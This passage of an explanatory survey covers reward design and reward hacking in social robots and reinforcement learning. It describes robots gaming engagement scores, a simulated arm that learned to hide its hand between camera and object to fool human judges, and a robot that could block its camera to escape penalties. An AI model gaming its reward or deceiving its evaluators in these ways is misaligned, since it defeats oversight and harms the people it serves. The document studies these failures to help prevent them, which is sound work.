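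In one version, the model judges each clip five times and lists the behaviour that supports each answer. The program measures uncertainty as the share of answers that disagree with the majority, so a four-to-one split gives 0.2 and a three-to-two split gives 0.4. If the uncertainty is above a set limit, the robot waits for clearer signs. Lindsey's reward instead turns every action into a number, even when the network has little evidence. However, the model can make the same mistake all five times, so agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy.

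Neither the drugstore nor the café researchers used the judgements as a reward. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a system that comes closer, called VLM-Social-Nav. A model looks at the scene and recommends a polite way to move, and the program turns this into a penalty that the robot's route planner tries to keep low. *RoboReward* (2026) tested models as a direct source of reward for physical tasks and found none that did well on every task. Rewards from a model trained for the purpose taught a real robot better than those from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but not as well as rewards from people.

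If a social robot learned from such a model, the model's errors would matter more than they do in these tests. Suppose the model sometimes rates polite attention as interest. In a test on recorded conversations, this might lower its accuracy by a few points. A learning robot would repeat whatever earned a high rating, and could end up talking in a way that people find hard to walk away from.

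## How the scores fail and what constraints can prevent

Rewriting the formula can fix some bad engagement scores, but others need a better sensor, a different sign of engagement or a different goal. The table sorts the main cases by what goes wrong, and separates failures that researchers observed from those inferred only from a published formula.

| Failure | Observed | Derived from a formula |
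|---|---|---|
| Gaming: the robot's own action raises the score | Aibo kept waving because the waves jolted its camera. Robovie II sped up for a person who stared at fast movements. | The iCub drums without a pause, or plays peek-a-boo with an empty chair. A talking robot asks trivial questions. |
| Misreading: the person's behaviour means something else | Three unhappy people stood still and watched Robovie II. Players of QTrobot's memory game shut their eyes to concentrate. | A keen player who hides twice in four seconds can get a peek-a-boo score of zero. |
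| Sensor failure: a fault enters the reward | QTrobot's program marked people down for sitting too far away. | Six brief errors by the iCub's face detector count as a hide. |
| Wrong goal: the score is right, but engagement is not what the person needs | A hospital robot that pursued attention struck people as more intrusive. | A visitor's friendly goodbye costs the robot its reward for attention. |

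Some cases fit two rows. For example, Aibo's jolting camera was a sensor fault, but it became a case of gaming once the robot learned to repeat the movement that caused the jolting.

There is little evidence of gaming by real social robots, and the Robovie II case rests on ATR's explanation of one person's behaviour. This lack of evidence isn't very reassuring, because most of these robots learned for only minutes, and the iCub's trials ended as soon as it had learned both games. Gaming can start late. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier experiments with other learning systems in which the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, but then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

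### What each safeguard blocks

| Safeguard | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each signal (Kaspar2) | The robot soon forgets actions that earn only a silent face or a voice without a face (observed) | A picture of a face beside a loud radio (derived) |
| Habituation (Kaspar2) | Steady reward from staring at one face (derived) | Looking away and back, which restarts the count (derived) |
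| Time limits on a lost face (iCub) | A single brief detector error, or a long absence if the robot keeps its hands down (derived) | Several brief errors that add up, and hiding from an empty chair (derived) |
| Overlap penalty (iCub) | Clashes during a drumming turn of fixed length (derived) | Longer turns that leave the partner no room (derived) |
| History constraint (iCub) | Drumming at someone who has stopped playing (derived) | Nonstop drumming at someone who taps once every four seconds (derived) |
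| Second signal (QTrobot's game points) | Holding attention while the person does badly at the game (observed with simulated players) | Errors in the more heavily weighted signal, such as a low score for closed eyes (derived) |

Most of these entries were derived algebraically because few researchers tested a safeguard separately. Stolarz and colleagues did train QTrobot with and without the game points, but Broz and colleagues did not test the iCub's overlap penalty or history constraint separately from the rest of its drumming score.

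Five of the six safeguards only change how much a signal counts and when, so they can't correct a signal that doesn't mean what the designer assumed. The sixth, adding a second signal, can do so only if the second signal isn't misleading in the same way.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Engineers sometimes add extra rewards to help a robot find a good policy sooner. This practice, called reward shaping, can change which policy is best. Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example with a bicycle. Every step costs 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. The engineer then adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back still costs 1, so riding back and forth earns 1 point per round trip, forever. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which a simulated cyclist with a similar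 bonus rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The engineer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the robot moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount, the weight the robot gives to a reward one step later. In the bicycle example there is no discounting, so γ is 1. If the potential rises by 3 at each position along the road, a step forward earns an extra 3 and a step back loses 3. A round trip then costs 2 points, just as it did before the engineer added anything.

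The potential lowers the long-run value of every action in a situation by the same amount, Φ(s), so it can't change which action is best. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains more intuitively that the robot gives back each potential at the next step. If the task can end, the potential has to be zero at the end, or the robot keeps the last one.

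Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the whole reward, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to cases where the engineer already partly knows how actions change the environment.

The iCub's overlap penalty and history constraint can change which policy is best. A robot that overlaps with its partner loses reward and never gets it back, and a robot that drums at a silent person loses its whole drumming score for as long as the silence lasts. The designers intended this, because they wanted drumming at a silent person to be a worse policy than it would otherwise have been, and a term that leaves the best policy unchanged can't do that.

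An engineer could instead use the whole drumming score as a potential, so that the robot earns only the changes in the score. Ignoring discounting, nonstop drumming over four beats would earn 0.45 as the score rose, nothing while it stayed there, and −0.45 when the person gave up. This removes the incentive to drum forever, but it also removes drumming from the goal. By the theorem, adding a potential doesn't change which policy is best under the original reward, so it can't correct that reward's flaws. If attention is the only other reward, the best policy is still whatever gets the most looks.

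The guarantee also applies to robots that add up their rewards. Kaspar2 instead judged an action by the highest reward in the seconds after it, so the guarantee would not cover a robot that learns that way.

According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), researchers have extended the safe kind of extra reward to potentials that change over time or depend on the action. One group published a method for turning any reward into a potential, but another group later showed that this method can change which policy is best. The second group's method shrinks the extra reward during training, so that the robot ends up learning from the original reward alone.

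Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares 12 families of methods and distinguishes adding to a reward from replacing it. Most hand-built engagement scores are replacements, because there is no separate measure of true engagement to add them to. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus given at every step can encourage delay, because the robot collects more reward the longer the task lasts. Lindsey's reward has this problem because it is always positive.

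### Learning from a reward that may be wrong

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, distinguish the true reward from the observed reward, the number that reaches the robot. The two can differ, as in their example of a house robot that stands in the shower because water short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward.

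They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward a robot collects than an ideal robot that knows the truth. Their first theorem shows that if any kind of error is possible, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible policy.

The proof pairs each possible world with its mirror image. For example, people might stare at a robot when they are content in one world and when they are alarmed in the other. If the robot receives the same reward for a stare in both, it cannot work out from its observations which world it is in, and whatever it does will be wrong in one of them. Robovie II faced nearly this problem with the three people who stood still in front of it.

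Assuming that reward errors are rare isn't enough to prevent large losses. Suppose errors could occur in ten situations, at most two of which are faulty, and true rewards range up to 1. Everitt and colleagues show that a robot can still lose an average of 0.9 per step, because an ordinary learning robot finds out what a situation is worth only by being in it. If its reward sensor always reports the maximum in the shower, no other evidence contradicts that reading.

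Their remedy is to let the robot learn about a situation from outside it, for instance from a person's later evaluation. If at most q situations produce false reports, the robot can find the true reward of any situation it can observe from more than 2q others by taking a majority vote of their reports. One report from a situation known to be safe is also enough.

The theorem is about the number of situations, but the same arithmetic applies to sensors. If at most one sensor is wrong at a time, three are enough to outvote it. With only two, the robot can detect that one is wrong but not which one.

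The sensors have to fail separately, though. Three face detectors that share the iCub's eye camera will all lose the face when the robot raises its hands. The body tracking that Wenninger and Skantze tested in 2026 would have the same problem if it used that camera.

Extra sensors help much less with misreadings. Three cameras could all detect that a person is standing still and looking at the robot, but none would show whether the person is comfortable. Everitt and colleagues note that systematic errors of judgement probably need different assumptions from sensor faults.

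They also found that some randomness can help. If genuinely good situations greatly outnumber faulty ones, a robot that picks at random among the options that look good enough will seldom land on a faulty one. The iCub drew its actions at random, which may have given it a little of this protection by accident.

### A human judge behind the same camera

A well-known case shows why the view matters even when people judge the robot. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method, developed with DeepMind, in which a person watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one. A program builds a reward from these choices. About 900 choices, made in less than an hour, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The team had spent two hours writing a reward for the same trick by hand and found the resulting backflip less elegant.

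In another task, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp objects. Instead it learned to hold its hand between the camera and an object, so the judges thought it was grasping the object. The team solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges see depth.

The iCub's hands also blocked a camera, but as a side effect of a game its designers wanted it to play. The simulated robot learned to block the view because doing so earned approval. Human judgement didn't prevent this because the judges relied on a single camera. A second angle would probably have exposed the problem.

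### When one reward rises and another falls

Skalse and colleagues ask when a proxy is completely safe to maximise. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if changing from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, and unhackable if no such change is possible.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a higher proxy score never means fewer clean rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is truly worth twice as much.

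Even the safer proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the kitchen every day scores 0 on that proxy but has a true value of 1. Cleaning only the attic, and only if a coin lands heads, has an average proxy score and true value of 0.5, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that if a robot can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. No engagement score is likely to meet that standard. If the robot has only a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, but an engineer can't use the theorem to find it without knowing the true reward.

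Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a pair as hackable even if the robot would never come across the policies in question. They conclude that engineers should prevent gaming by limiting the available policies or how hard the robot optimises. Some of the social robots had limits on their policies. Robovie II could not come closer than 15 cm however much a person stared at it, and Lindsey could not repeat a description to the same group.

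*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the unhackable standard "clearly too restrictive" and offers a looser one. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the robot's behaviour before learning. Under this standard, hacking occurs when the policy with the highest proxy reward does worse on the true reward than the reference policy.

This suits social robots better because an engineer can test for it with an independent measure of what people want. Lindsey's fixed tours would be a natural reference policy, and visitors' ratings of the fixed and learned tours could serve as the independent measure.

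*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) builds on that definition. It uses feedback to correct a proxy, and proves that under its assumptions the best policy for the repaired reward does no worse than the reference policy. In practice this depends on good feedback. Akalin and Loutfi report that people who train robots give feedback less often over time and give more praise than criticism, so a repair based on their feedback could reflect both tendencies.

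### Repairing the drumming score

The iCub's drumming score adds up both partners' drumming, so a robot can make up for its partner's silence by drumming more. One repair is to count the smaller of the two amounts instead:

repaired score = (smaller of R and H − B) ÷ N

As before, R and H are the timesteps in which the robot and the human drum, B is the overlap and N is 40. Both partners' drumming now has to be measured in the same unit. The original program counts the robot's whole drumming action but only the instant of each human beat, so a fair exchange with four beats would score only 4 ÷ 40 = 0.10. If each human beat instead counts as half a second of drumming, four beats half a second apart fill 20 timesteps.

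| What happens in four seconds | R | H | B | Original formula | Repaired formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each drums for 2 s, no overlap | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Robot drums for 3 s, person for 1 s | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Robot drums throughout, person for one timestep | 40 | 1 | 1 | 0.4875 | 0 |
| Robot drums throughout, person for 2 s | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Person drums throughout, robot listens | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

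The repaired score equals the smaller of the two solo times. A robot that never stops drumming now scores zero, whatever its partner does, because the person has no solo time. The score is also zero when the person is silent, so the history constraint becomes unnecessary.

The repair also fits people's preferences in the experiment with Kaspar's three timing rules. We can roughly estimate the repaired score by dividing the total playing time of the partner who played less by the three minutes of each game. The game that Kaspar dominated, which people liked least, gets 0.21 at most, and the other two get 0.39 and 0.37. The original formula ranked the dominated game highest. Our estimates treat each game as one long window, so they are a poor guide to the score from moment to moment.

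The last row of the table shows the new weakness. The robot earns nothing by listening to a long solo, and it can earn more by breaking in. Suppose a person has been drumming alone for at least four seconds when the robot starts. Both play for half a second, and then the person stops. Two seconds after the robot started, the window holds 20 timesteps of the person alone, 5 of overlap and 15 of the robot alone. The score has risen from 0 to 15 ÷ 40 = 0.375.

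Interrupting raises the robot's score only if the person stops playing. Otherwise the robot has no solo time and its score stays at zero, so it loses nothing by trying and would learn to interrupt people who are polite enough to stop.

Another rule could give the robot credit for a turn only if the turn starts after half a second of silence. But the robot could then never earn that credit with a person who doesn't pause that long, and half a second is another guess that needs testing.

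### Scoring good and bad scenes before training

An engineer can find most of these loopholes by writing down a few scenes and working out their scores. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, recommend this as one of eight checks on a reward function. The engineer picks two sequences of events, one of which people would clearly agree is better, and checks whether the reward function scores that one higher.

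One test of published rewards for self-driving cars compared a scene in which the car stays parked with one in which it drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crash the higher score.

The hand-built engagement scores don't do well either. The figures below come from worked examples in earlier sections.

| Reward | Better scene | Worse scene |
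|---|---|---|
| iCub drumming | Fair exchange: 0.30 | Robot never stops: 0.45 |
| iCub peek-a-boo | Each hides for a second: 0.50 | Robot hides from an empty chair: 1.00 |
| Robovie II | Person chats and shifts about: 300 | Person stands frozen and stares: 500 |
| QTrobot memory game | Eyes closed, five words right: −1 | Eyes on the robot, five words wrong: 2 |

In all four cases the worse scene scores higher. An engineer could have found this with a pencil, before any robot met a person.

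Another check is to calculate how much risk a reward makes worthwhile. Suppose a robot earns 3 points when a passer-by uses its service, loses 1 when it bothers someone, and gets 0 for keeping quiet. Speaking up breaks even at one success in four, because ¼ × 3 − ¾ × 1 = 0. If bothering three people to help one seems excessive, the penalty is too small. When Knox and colleagues did the equivalent calculation for cars, none of the nine rewards required safer driving than their estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17, although one of the nine was for a racing game.

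They also check for missing outcomes and for rewards that prescribe a method instead of measuring a result. At least 13 of the 19 papers in their survey rewarded methods, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. Rewarding a robot for faces turned towards it does much the same if the designer really wants people to enjoy the game or remember the words.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other general method for validating driving rewards, and argues that traffic is too complicated for anyone to check every loophole by hand. Many engagement scores, however, are simple enough for a computer to check completely. The iCub's drumming score depends on how 40 timesteps divide among four cases: the robot drums alone, the person drums alone, both drum, or neither does. There are only 12,341 ways to divide them, so a program could rank them all by score, and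 an engineer would find nonstop drumming near the top.

### The trouble with trial and error

Designers mostly adjust a reward until the robot behaves as they want. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with research experience or training in the field a small simulated world. A creature has to eat as often as possible but can't eat while it is thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. Participants chose a learning algorithm and set a reward for each of four states, such as hungry but not thirsty.

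Of the rewards that participants submitted, 53% failed to encode the task in at least one layout of the food and water. One participant gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, because that seemed better than being both hungry and thirsty. Under that reward, the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever.

The usual mistake was to judge how good each state is and forget that the learner adds up its rewards over time. Of the participants, 83% reasoned this way, and only 30% mentioned accumulation. Designers of engagement scores can easily make the same mistake. If a robot gets a point for each moment of attention, it earns the most by never letting the interaction end.

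Trial and error also fits a reward to the learning method used to test it. Among 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate test of 5,196 rewards, a modest change in the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, changed the ranking almost completely. So the iCub's success is weak evidence that its score would work in a robot that learns by Q-learning.

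Newer tools are meant to replace some of this guesswork. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward's ranking of recorded behaviour agrees with a person's. The paper tested it with 11 practitioners who had to choose between rewards. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) used it to help people tune a reward for a simulated moon landing. The preferences came from one of the researchers, who compared 148 pairs of clips. For a social robot, the people in the recordings would be the natural judges, because they know whether they were enjoying themselves.

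### Measuring success and handling blocked views

Once training starts, the reward can't also be the test of success, because a robot that games the reward will pass the test. Broz and colleagues avoided this by counting the iCub's turns from video. The number of completed tours was a weaker check on Lindsey, because the robot might have raised it by finishing tours with no audience. A short questionnaire or a second visit would be harder for the robot to influence directly. Designers also need to keep testing after the robot seems to have learned, since gaming may appear only then.

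If the program logs how confident each detector was, an engineer can later tell a bored person from a blocked camera. During learning, the program should skip the update when the view is blocked, rather than record a reward of zero. Suppose an action is worth 0.8, but the camera loses its view in half the tries. Recording zeros would bring the robot's estimate down to around 0.4, below an action that reliably earns 0.5. If the program skips those tries, the estimate stays around 0.8.

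In peek-a-boo, the robot's hands block its view every time it hides, so skipping alone would leave it with no information about hiding. The program has to wait until the hands come down and credit the hiding action with what it detects then, as Kaspar2's look-ahead did.

Withholding reward creates its own loophole, because a robot whose score can go negative, as in QTrobot's memory game, could avoid a penalty by blocking its camera. Faces also disappear when people lose interest and turn away, so a program that skips every moment without a face will discard much of the evidence that the robot is boring. It should skip a moment only when there is separate evidence that something is blocking the view, such as the position of the robot's own arms. Logging the share of time that the camera is blocked during each action would help developers notice a robot using this loophole. They could then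 check the video of any action that usually blocks the camera and that the robot chooses more and more often.
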